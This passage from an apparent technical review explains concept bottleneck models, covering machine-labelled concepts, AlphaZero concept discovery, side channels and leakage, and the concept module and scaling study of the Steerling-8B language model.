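The blends u₁ and u₂ each mix size with brightness, but they are also independent of each other, follow the same bell curve as before, and determine z₁ and z₂ exactly. One model could therefore generate the pictures from size and brightness and another from the blends. Both would produce the same distribution of pictures, so collecting more pictures wouldn't help to choose between the models.

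The theorem extends this to any two or more independent, continuously distributed factors. There are always infinitely many ways to re-describe the data so that every new variable depends on every original factor, yet the new variables have the same joint distribution as the original factors.

Disentangled representations may still exist, and a method may sometimes find one, but a method that reliably does so must rely on something besides the data, such as an assumption. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is built on the assumption that features add together and that only a few are active at once. If size and brightness were usually zero, the blends would fit this assumption less well, because both blends would generally be active whenever either factor was. The assumption may be wrong, though, and *Discover-then-Name* acknowledges that sparsity doesn't guarantee features that match human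 concepts.

The alternative is supervision, but labels for the final answer may not be enough. The even-number model described earlier got every answer right with the meanings of "zero" and "one" swapped. Accurate labels for the concepts themselves address this problem directly.

### When machines do the labelling

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data, replace human annotators. They used three image collections whose labels were already known, from human annotators or otherwise, and gave every system the same concept list so that a bad list couldn't explain bad results.

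The quality of the machine labels depended heavily on the images. On birds, Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a written description, averaged 97% precision and 90% recall. (Precision is the share of reported attributes that are present, and recall is the share of present attributes that the model reports.) On celebrity faces, the best annotator reached 69% and 67%. On simple computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, the best annotator overall scored barely above 30% on both. Debole and colleagues suspect that these scenes were too different from the photographs the annotators had trained on, because the concepts, such as colours, are basic.

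Bad concept labels often did little damage to the final answers, so a developer who checked only the answers would have missed the problem. On the faces, the task was to predict the celebrity's recorded gender from concepts such as hair colour and glasses. Models trained on machine labels scored between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1, and a bottleneck trained on human labels scored 0.95. But on the concepts themselves, the machine-labelled models scored between 0.32 and 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the human-labelled bottleneck. On birds, one machine-labelled model came within 0.01 of the human-labelled bottleneck's score for species, but scored 0.25 on concepts, compared with the bottleneck's 0.91.

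The precision and recall figures are probably out of date. Debole and colleagues chose relatively small annotators, partly because larger ones cost more to run, and vision models have improved a lot since April 2025. De Santis and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which is stronger than any of the annotators in Debole's test, but they had no human labels to compare it with. Their bird concept layer scored 90% at reproducing GPT-4.1's labels on new images (on a measure where guessing scores 50%). This shows that the labels are consistent enough to learn, but they could still be wrong. Better annotators seem less likely to close the gap between answer accuracy and concept accuracy, because the answer score doesn't penalise a wrong concept that happens to be useful. A developer would still need experts to label at least a sample of the images to find out whether machine labels are good enough.

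### How far human concepts go

In the examples so far, somebody could have written down the missing concept. AlphaZero is a harder test because it learned chess without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes can read many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for the concepts that people didn't already have.

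They represented a concept as a direction v in the space of AlphaZero's internal vectors. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with an inferior line from its search, and looked for the sparsest direction that scored the preferred line at least as high at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the internal vectors at step t of the preferred and inferior lines. The calculation uses no human labels. The researchers then removed 97.6% of the candidates because another network couldn't learn them. They removed another 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't consistently account for them better than human games did.

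The four grandmasters together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and 24 of 51 new puzzles afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The sample is tiny, and the grandmasters may have improved partly because they learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general, rather than because they learned the concepts.

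In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left Black's king vulnerable, so White could later sacrifice the queen. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the way AlphaZero combined such ideas surprised the grandmaster.

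If a concept layer's final stage simply adds up each concept's contribution, it can't represent combinations like this, where one idea matters only together with another, unless the combination has its own concept. Schut and colleagues also found their concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, so they taught the concepts through examples. A vocabulary of short phrases might therefore leave out concepts that people can learn. A developer could attach examples to a concept instead of a name, though an overseer would need time to study them.

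Human concepts can also add something that a network lacks. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* that vision models often group images by appearance where people group them by kind. One model represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because the images had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

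To change this, they used 4.7 million human answers about which of three objects was the odd one out. They first adjusted one model, the teacher, so that its distances between images matched people's answers. The teacher then answered the same question for ten million new sets of three images, and other models trained on its answers. Before this training, one of these models agreed with the majority human choice 36% of the time on sets of broadly different objects, where guessing would give 33%. Afterwards it agreed 66% of the time, slightly more than people agreed with each other. The training also moved images of lizards closer to those of other animals.

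The models also generalised better. When they classified images after seeing one labelled example of each class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set. It also rose on all four benchmarks in which the test images come from different subgroups than the training images. Every model improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify.

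This is good evidence that human structure doesn't have to reduce capability, at least when examples are scarce or conditions change. It's weaker evidence that the same is true of a concept list, because Muttenthaler and colleagues changed the distances between images without naming individual variables. Their models also didn't have to pass their answers through a bottleneck, so they could keep using information that no human concept covers.

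## Building a concept bottleneck into a classifier

Once a developer has chosen the concepts and found labels for them, the model still has to compute its answer from those concepts. In 2020, Koh and colleagues described a simple way to make an ordinary neural network do this. They resize one layer to have one number per concept and add a term to the training loss that pulls each number towards its concept's label.

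By 2009, some systems for recognising faces and animals already predicted attributes first, then used them to predict the answer, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed that a modern network with a concept layer could compete with ordinary networks on accuracy, and most later designs change one part of theirs.

### Two predictors and two losses

The concept layer divides the network into two parts. The *concept predictor*, g, turns the input x into a list of concept values ĉ. The *label predictor*, f, computes the answer ŷ from that list alone:

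ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

An invented knee grader with two concepts shows how this works. Suppose its label predictor is

severity = 0.5 + 1.0 × spurs + 2.0 × narrowing

For one X-ray, g predicts 0.2 for spurs and 0.9 for narrowing, so the severity is 0.5 + 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.5. A clinician sees an obvious bone spur in the image and changes the spur value to 1, which raises the severity to 0.5 + 1.0 + 1.8 = 3.3. The clinician could have worked out this change in advance because the formula is short enough to read.

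Training has to get both the answer and the concepts right, so it uses two losses. L_Y measures how far the answer is from the correct one, y, and L_C measures how far the concept values are from their labels, c:

L = L_Y(ŷ, y) + λ L_C(ĉ, c)

The developer sets λ, which determines how much the concept errors count in the total loss. Suppose both findings should have been 1 and the severity 3.5, and both losses are squared errors. Before the clinician's correction, L_Y is 1² = 1 and L_C is 0.8² + 0.1² = 0.65. If λ is 1, the concept errors make up 0.65 of a total loss of 1.65. If λ is 0.01, they make up only 0.0065 of 1.0065, so fixing them would barely reduce the loss that training minimizes.

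### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. In *independent* training, f learns from the true concept labels and receives g's predictions only when the model is in use. It therefore works well when a clinician enters true values, but it hasn't been trained on g's mistakes.

In *sequential* training, the developer trains g first, freezes it, and then trains f on g's predictions. This lets f compensate for g's consistent errors. If g tends to underrate bone spurs, for instance, f can give them more weight. However, Knab and colleagues note in their survey that people don't necessarily know what values g usually produces, so their corrections can have unexpected effects.

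In *joint* training, both parts learn at once from the combined loss, so g can also adjust its concept values to suit f. This can improve the answers while making the concept values less accurate. Suppose g can't detect the spur in the X-ray above and leaves the spur value at 0.2. It can still reach the right severity by raising narrowing to 1.4, because 0.5 + 0.2 + 2.8 = 3.5. With λ at 0.01, the loss falls from 1.0065 to 0.008, even though the narrowing value is now further from the truth. If the clinician then correctly changes spurs to 1, the predicted severity rises from the right value to 4.3.

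A larger λ limits this. If f stays fixed and λ is 100, the loss is lowest when the narrowing value is about 1.02. Such compensation may explain why, in the experiment described earlier, true findings made the grades slightly worse when the concepts had too little weight in training.

### Results in 2020

The table shows the results Koh and colleagues reported for each kind of training. The knee error is the typical distance between the predicted grade and the right one, where grades run from 0 to 3.

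| Model | Knee X-rays: typical error | Birds: species misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Network that also reports concepts, without a bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The last row suggests that the loss of accuracy on birds came from forcing the answer through the concepts, not from learning them. A network that learned to report the concepts but computed its answer separately did better than the ordinary network on both tasks. However, such a network doesn't allow interventions.

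Why did the bottleneck do no harm on knees? Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which both predictors are linear and the concepts determine the answer, apart from noise. They compared each model's excess error, which is its error beyond that of the best possible model. With enough training examples,

excess error with bottleneck / excess error without ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

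Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the answers and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and answers four times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most (0.04 + 1) / 5, or about a fifth. So a bottleneck helps most when a few reliable concepts summarise a large input. Real image networks aren't linear, but the knee results are consistent with this. A sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the X-rays did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them.

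A bottleneck can also reduce errors when test conditions differ from training conditions. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so birds with that attribute appear against varied backgrounds in training, and the background is a poorer clue to the attribute than to the species.

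Correcting the concepts worked best after independent training. On the knee task, the independently trained model was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections, but the most accurate once all ten findings were replaced with their true values. On the bird task, the joint model was the most accurate bottleneck without corrections, but corrections did not improve it. This was partly because its label predictor received raw scores, with no fixed value that meant "present". Giving the predictor probabilities between 0 and 1 instead made corrections work better, but raised the error without them from 19.9% to 22.4%.

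These intervention results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, because they depend on the assumptions that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species have the same attributes. Skirzyński and colleagues also use their synthetic benchmarks to test how well concept bottleneck models help people make decisions.

### Doing without concept labels

The method in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) reduces the work of labelling concepts by starting from a trained network. It produces a new model that computes its answers from the concepts, so it goes further than post-hoc interpretability, despite its name.

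One method removes the network's last layer, so that the network turns each image into a vector. For each concept, it uses 50 images that show the concept and 50 that don't. These can come from a different data set than the one used to train the network. A simple classifier learns to separate the two groups' vectors, and the direction that separates them represents the concept. The concept's value for a new image is how far the image's vector extends in that direction. A sparse linear layer then computes the answer from these values. When example images are lacking, CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, can turn the concept's name into a direction.

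A concept bottleneck worked well for telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, where doctors already have a suitable vocabulary. With only eight concepts, it ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the original network. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 everyday categories, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. The researchers suspect that their 170 general-purpose concepts could not separate such fine categories.

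The design also lets people edit the whole model instead of correcting one case at a time. In one experiment, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog. The researchers set the weight of "dog" to zero in the calculation for "table" and scaled up the remaining weights. Across ten tests like this, such edits raised average accuracy on new photographs from 65.6% to 75.0% without new data. Retraining on the new kind of photograph raised it to 85.9%.

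Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated the choice of concepts as well. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the features of each class, then removed phrases that were too long, too close to a class name or too similar to each other. They used CLIP to score how well each training image matched each remaining phrase. They then trained a new layer to produce values that rise and fall with CLIP's scores, and dropped any concept the layer could not reproduce well. Finally, they trained a sparse layer to compute each class from about 25 to 35 concepts.

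This made it practical to build a bottleneck for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. The resulting model used 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network. Some of that loss came from the sparse final layer, because an ordinary network with an equally sparse final layer reached 74.4%. With automation, however, a concept means whatever CLIP associates with a phrase, which may not be what a person means by it.

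The accuracy of these models doesn't show that their concepts are meaningful. De Santis and colleagues illustrated this with random words. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests post-hoc bottlenecks similarly, by replacing the concepts with random directions.

### Adding a path around the concepts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a hybrid for cases where the concepts are incomplete. It adds a side channel, r, which works directly from the network's original vector v:

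ŷ = f(ĉ) + r(v)

They train r last, with the concept part frozen, so that it learns only to make up for what the concepts miss. The table shows how much accuracy each design lost, in percentage points, relative to the unconstrained network in its own paper. On birds, that network reached 61.2% for the post-hoc models and 76.7% for the label-free model.

| Images | Post-hoc bottleneck | Post-hoc hybrid | Label-free bottleneck |
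|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 18.1 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 200 bird species | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet | not tested | not tested | 4.2 |
| Places365 (types of scene) | not tested | not tested | 4.9 |

The hybrid recovers nearly all the accuracy, but people have less control over it, because removing "dog" from the concept part doesn't remove whatever r has learned about dogs. Repeating the edits on the hybrid raised average accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 9.3 for the strict version. When 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove, the difference was much smaller, with gains of 9.4 points for the hybrid and 9.9 for the strict version.

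Hybrids that learn their extra variables together with the concepts have a more serious problem. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found in *Concept Embedding Models* that such models were accurate, but correcting their concepts had little effect on their answers. The researchers proposed giving each concept more capacity instead of adding unlabelled variables.

In their design, the network computes two vectors for each concept, c⁺ for when it is present and c⁻ for when it is absent. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and mixes the vectors accordingly:

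ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

If the model predicts a probability p of 0.2 that bone spurs are present, the label predictor receives a mix of 20% of the "present" vector, c⁺, and 80% of the "absent" vector. If a clinician sees a spur and sets p to 1, the label predictor receives only c⁺. To prepare the model for such corrections, the researchers replaced each predicted probability with the true value a quarter of the time during training.

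These models matched or beat networks trained without concepts. On a celebrity-face task with only six concepts for 256 classes, they were about five percentage points more accurate. Corrections also improved their answers more than those of ordinary bottlenecks.

The weakness is that the network computes c⁺ from the image, so two images that both contain a bone spur can have different vectors for it. In the bird model, birds of the same species had similar vectors for "has white wings", so the vectors encoded more than wing colour. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present this as a richer representation of the concept, and stress that all the information still passes through concepts that had labels in training.

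*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) treats the vectors as a side channel, which seems the better description for oversight. In one of the bird experiments, each of the 28 concepts had a vector of 16 numbers, so the label predictor received 448 numbers, while a reader would have had 28 probabilities to inspect.

### Measuring and limiting the side channel

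Debot and Marra measure how much a model relies on its side channel by replacing the channel's content with something that doesn't depend on the input and counting how often the model still gives the same answer. Models trained only for accuracy often changed their answers, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits themselves, which gave the model everything it needed. A model can therefore end up relying on a side channel meant to fill gaps in the concepts for information the concepts already contain.

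A regulariser can reduce a model's reliance on the side channel by penalising differences between its answers with and without that channel. In a model that predicts whether a celebrity looks young, the penalty reduced accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. It also shifted many of the largest weights in the final layer from unnamed variables to concepts such as grey hair.

The penalty sometimes reduces accuracy much more. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two findings is present. No weighted sum of the findings gets all four cases right, so a model with a linear label predictor needs the side channel to carry the combination, even though the concepts are complete. On the digit task, models with simple label predictors were accurate only if they depended on the side channel, and those that didn't were very inaccurate. A more flexible label predictor can solve the task from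 the concepts alone, but it is harder for people to follow how it uses them.

### Strict and loose bottlenecks

A bottleneck can let extra information through even without an added side channel. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared *hard* bottlenecks, which pass on each concept only as present or absent, with *soft* ones, which pass on graded values or vectors.

The difference is clearest on PartImageNet, where the models sorted photographs into 158 classes using 40 concepts for parts of objects. These concepts carry far too little information to tell the classes apart, and even a classifier given the true concept labels reached only about 12% accuracy. The hard bottlenecks came close to that limit, at 9% to 10%, while the soft ones reached 71% to 75%, close to the 77% of an unconstrained network.

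The soft models could not have reached that accuracy using the named concepts alone. The simplest of them was 71% accurate with one graded value per concept. Values of 0.91 and 0.97 both mean that a part is present, but the label predictor can use the difference between them to tell two classes apart. This is leakage, and Alshami and colleagues found almost none of it in the hard models. The concept scores did not reveal the leakage, because both hard and soft models identified 98% to 99% of the concepts correctly. A developer who looked only at the soft models' scores would think they were both readable and accurate.

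Hard bottlenecks reduce accuracy much less when the concepts are nearly complete. On birds, the hard models reached 72% to 73%, about the same as the unconstrained network's 73%. But having many concepts isn't enough. Pascal-Part, another collection of labelled object parts, has four times as many concepts as classes, yet the hard models reached only 52% to 70%, compared with 80% to 83% for the soft models and 89% for the unconstrained network. Some of this gap may arise because hard bottlenecks are also more difficult to optimise.

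Most research has gone into the looser kind of bottleneck. Knab and colleagues found that graded concept values and linear label predictors are clearly the most common choices in the designs they surveyed. More than 80% of the papers deal only with images, no training method has become standard, and few studies test interventions with real users.

A developer can test whether the concepts are sufficient by training a classifier on the true concept labels alone. If it does nearly as well as an unconstrained network, as it might for knee X-rays, a hard bottleneck should lose little accuracy. If it does much worse, the developer can look for more concepts, accept the loss, or let extra information through. For that last option, an explicit side channel beside hard concepts is safer than soft values, because an overseer can switch off the side channel and check whether the answer changes. With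 soft values, the overseer can't separate the part of a value that means "bone spur" from the part that means something else.

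## Building concepts into a language model

About a hundred attributes are nearly enough for a classifier to distinguish 200 bird species. A language model predicts the next word from a vocabulary of about 100,000 entries, on any subject, so no short list of concepts could be close to complete. Researchers who build concepts into language models therefore use very long lists, a side channel, or both.

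In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) started with classification tasks where a short list of concepts is enough, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. They asked ChatGPT for relevant concepts, scored how well each training text matched each one, and trained a concept layer on those scores. They then added a linear layer to compute the class from the concepts. On four data sets, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary model's. To generate text, they had to add unnamed variables alongside the named concepts.

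*Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (2024) applies the idea to proteins, which a model can treat as sentences written in amino acids. In its model, CB-pLM, each variable in one layer stands for a property of the protein, and a linear layer uses these variables to predict missing amino acids. Versions with 24 million to 3 billion weights predicted the missing amino acids about as well as ordinary protein models. Aya Ismail, who led the work, later co-founded Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B.

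Steerling-8B extends the approach to general text. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in showing that this has few drawbacks, because the model powers Clarity, a platform announced in *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026).

### A library drawn from the training text

Madsen and colleagues found no existing concept list broad enough, so they built Atlas, a system that derives concepts from the kind of text the model will learn from. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model, then tagged each passage with phrases for its topic, purpose and tone. A passage about catching rare Pokémon got "gaming", "how-to" and "random-generation".

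This produced about 14 million different tags, many of them near-synonyms. The researchers grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, threw out about 17,000 whose tags didn't belong together, and had Mistral write a name and a one-sentence description for each of the rest. After merging near-duplicates and adding a few short lists of their own, they had 33,732 labels.

The library reflects what people write about rather than what an overseer might want to know. Science accounts for 38% of it, and three branches of mathematics supply more than 3,700 concepts. There are about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups, and eight for topics relevant to alignment. The library is therefore much more useful for checking whether the model is writing about algebra than for checking whether it is misleading a user.

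A smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, learned to apply the labels and then annotated about 11 billion passages containing 1.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). At the usual estimate of two operations per weight per token, this labelling takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 2% of the computation that trained Steerling-8B. The scaling study described below does not include it.

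The labels are often only loosely accurate. Mistral rated them from 1 to 5, where 2 means weakly or tangentially related and 3 means moderately present. Its own original tags averaged 3.62, but the small annotator's labels averaged 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count any rating of 2 or higher as a success because they consider missing a concept more harmful than including a marginal one. People who rated samples from the earlier stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

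### Do people recognise the concepts?

Mistral had tagged the passages, named the clusters and judged the results, so Madsen and colleagues also ran a study with people. For each concept, they listed the words that are unusually common in the passages carrying its label, ranked by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

A word that is a hundred times as frequent in those passages as in the whole collection has a lift of 100.

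In the first stage, nine people saw word lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They named each list and rated whether it formed a recognisable concept. They judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27%, and an incoherent one in 17%.

In the second stage, eight people rated how well names fitted the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names that other participants had written averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored much lower, at 2.72 and 2.08 depending on how the researchers chose them.

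This is decent evidence that the names aren't merely fluent. Atlas's lead over the human names is less impressive because the participants saw only the word lists, whereas Mistral had named each cluster from 50 to 100 tags. The larger limitation is that the study compares names with text and doesn't examine Steerling-8B itself, so it can't establish that the variable the model computes for "sports" represents sports.

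### Splitting a score into concepts

Most language models write one token at a time, from left to right. Steerling-8B is instead a *diffusion* language model, trained to fill in masked tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, starting with every token masked and filling in the most probable one first. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because it makes it possible to measure how much a word in the prompt matters, by comparing the model's output with and without that word. A mask can stand in for the missing word because the model was trained on masked text.

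In an ordinary model, the network's last vector, h, goes straight to the output layer, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B has a concept module in between, which splits the vector into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the named concepts. Each has an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1, which depends on the text, and a vector Kᵢ, which training fixes once for all texts. The module multiplies the two and adds up the results:

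k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢ Kᵢ

The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model forms without labels. The third part is the *residual*, ε = h − k̂ − û, which is whatever the concepts fail to reproduce. The output layer is linear, so the score for any token y splits the same way, with W_y standing for that token's weights:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose the score for "embryo" is 3.6, made up of 2.0 from named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.1 from the residual. If "genetics" has an activation of 0.8 and its vector multiplied by the weights for "embryo" gives 1.5, then it contributes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to the score. Setting its activation to zero and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the score by that same amount, to 2.4. To keep these breakdowns short, the final model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token.

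The exactness is less of an achievement than it sounds. Substituting the definition of the residual gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

The output layer therefore receives the same vector as it would without the concept module, as Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix. The parts always add up to the original vector because one of them is defined as the remainder. The concepts therefore don't form a bottleneck like the one in the knee grader, where information that fits no finding can't reach the grade. Whether the concepts matter depends on the size and meaning of the three parts, which depend on training.

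Madsen and colleagues also trained a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion weights, without the residual. Its loss was clearly higher throughout, and its accuracy levelled off at about 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, where guessing would give 25%. So a strict bottleneck hurt performance even with 100,000 unnamed concepts to represent what the library lacks.

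That is somewhat at odds with the company's earlier account. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a design with no residual and reported only a small, constant penalty. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), adds that deleting the residual from the finished model has little effect on several benchmarks. Both results could hold, since a network may need the residual to learn well but depend on it less afterwards.

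### What the training rewards

Four losses shape the parts, and in the main training run they have equal weight:

L = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting masked tokens. L_concept compares the named activations with Atlas's labels, but a label covers a whole passage and doesn't say which token expresses the concept. Training therefore combines the activations k_t at the masked tokens in the passage into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

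1 − Π_t (1 − k_t)

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93, so one strongly activated token is enough to make the result high. The loss treats any concept that Atlas missed as absent, so these omissions train the model not to detect concepts that are present.

L_rec trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the correctly labelled named part. If they succeed, little is left for the residual. L_indep penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts, so that the unnamed concepts don't duplicate the library. The researchers also blank out some of the residual at random during training, so that the model relies on it less.

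Early in training, the output layer always receives the named concepts as Atlas labelled them instead of the model's own predictions. The share of these substitutions later falls to half. Substitution is meant to limit leakage, in which the loss for predicting tokens pushes extra information into the named activations. When Madsen and colleagues let the share fall to zero early on in a small-scale test, the match between concepts and the words they favour stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, instead of reaching 3.7. The model predicted text just as well, so capability scores alone would not have revealed the problem. In a final stage of 150 billion tokens, the researchers phased out the substitutions, because a model in use has no correct labels to use in place of its predictions, and the match held up.

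### The five conditions

Madsen and colleagues derive this design from five conditions for what they call inherent interpretability. The first three make up causal faithfulness, and the last two make up semantic faithfulness.

| Condition | Requirement | What is meant to secure it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variable is part of the computation that produces the output | The concept module |
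| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change to within a set tolerance | The linear output layer |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for changes of that kind | Masked tokens in training, and limits on how far concepts may be changed |
| Interpretation | The description is accurate | Atlas's labels and the concept loss |
| Coverage | The explained variables account for at least a set share of the output, and the rest is reported | The reconstruction loss and the blanking of the residual |

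Agreement is exact for the "genetics" edit above, which changes an activation in the module and recomputes one score. It isn't guaranteed for *steering*, the method Guide Labs uses to control whole passages of text. Steering adds a concept's vector in the network's earlier layers, and the split of the final score can't be used to predict how that changes the computation in the rest of the network.

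Steering worked poorly at first for this reason. After the main training run, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. The model had never been pushed this way in training, so the validity condition failed. The researchers then added short training phases in which they injected concepts and rewarded the model for responding. A language model rated the steered text for how clearly it expressed the concept and how well it read, and the combined score rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Describing the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 with the earlier version of the model.

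Subtracting a concept's vector to remove the concept can also raise the scores of unrelated words whose vectors point in the opposite direction. For example, subtracting the vector for academic publishing lowered the scores of publishing words but raised the score of "breakpoints". The researchers now lower only the scores of words that the concept favours. This seems sensible, but it is no longer the simple deletion that the explanation describes.

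### The scaling study

To find out what the module costs, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: left-to-right and diffusion, each with and without concepts. They fixed a compute budget, trained four to six sizes of model on it (the smaller the model, the more text it could process), and estimated the size with the lowest loss. They did this at four budgets per family and fitted

L*(C) = a C^α

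where C is the compute and L* is the lowest loss. An exponent α of −0.060 means that ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.060, or about 0.87. A second formula, fitted to all the models together, includes a floor, L∞, which the loss approaches as models and data grow without limit:

L(P, D) = L∞ + A/P^a + B/D^b

Here P is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and training results determine the other constants. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

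| Family | Exponent α | Estimated floor L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The best number of weights also grew faster with compute in the concept models. The exponent rose from 0.528 to 0.621 in the left-to-right family and from 0.632 to 0.686 in the diffusion family.

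Madsen and colleagues describe this as a small, fixed offset instead of a growing penalty, but a fixed change in an exponent makes the gap between models vary with compute. Taken literally, the table implies that concept models improve faster with compute than ordinary ones and would eventually overtake them. The estimated floor for left-to-right models falls from 1.86 to 1.19 when concepts are added, which would be a remarkable benefit if it were real.

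The concept models' steeper loss curve almost certainly doesn't reflect a growing advantage. The concept library is the same size in every model, so in the smallest, which has a network of about 9 million weights, the concept module adds another 74 million. The module therefore makes up 89% of that model's weights, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest concept models use most of their compute on a library they are too small to use well, which inflates their losses and makes the fitted line steeper. If the module raised the loss by 10% at the lowest compute budget and by 3% at the highest, the fitted exponent would suggest an advantage that keeps growing, even though the loss penalty had only shrunk. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which means that the exponents can't establish how large the penalty eventually is.

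The comparison also covers a narrower range of compute than the headline figure of three orders of magnitude. The ordinary models were trained with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 17, and the concept models with 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰, a factor of about 31. The range exceeds a thousandfold only if it includes Steerling-8B itself, at 7.6 × 10²² operations, and that model has no counterpart without concepts.

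Two numbers would give a more direct answer. One is the difference in loss between models with and without concepts at the same compute. Madsen and colleagues plot the losses of all four families but don't tabulate these differences or fit a trend to them. The other is the loss of an 8-billion-weight model trained on the same data without the module, but they report no such model. Their best direct evidence comes from an earlier study, in which Ismail and colleagues trained matched pairs at three sizes and found that average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same with and without concepts. However, those models used the earlier design with no residual, which hurt performance in the later experiment.

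### Predicted and actual performance

The researchers also used the small diffusion models with concepts to predict Steerling-8B's loss. The formula with a floor predicted 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is a good prediction for an extrapolation to about 250 times the largest budget in the study. The simpler formula, a straight line on a logarithmic plot, predicted 2.25, which was much too low. Some of that error comes from ignoring the floor, and some probably comes from the inflated losses at the small end.

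A developer can therefore use small concept models to plan a large one. But because the prediction uses only models with concepts, it doesn't show how much better the large model would have been without them.

The benchmark comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the concept module. Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven tests, while six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute, average 57.8%. It beats LLaMA 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but trails OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The other models also had different training data, and all except LLaDA 8B generate text in a different way. Any of these differences could affect the scores more than the concept module does.

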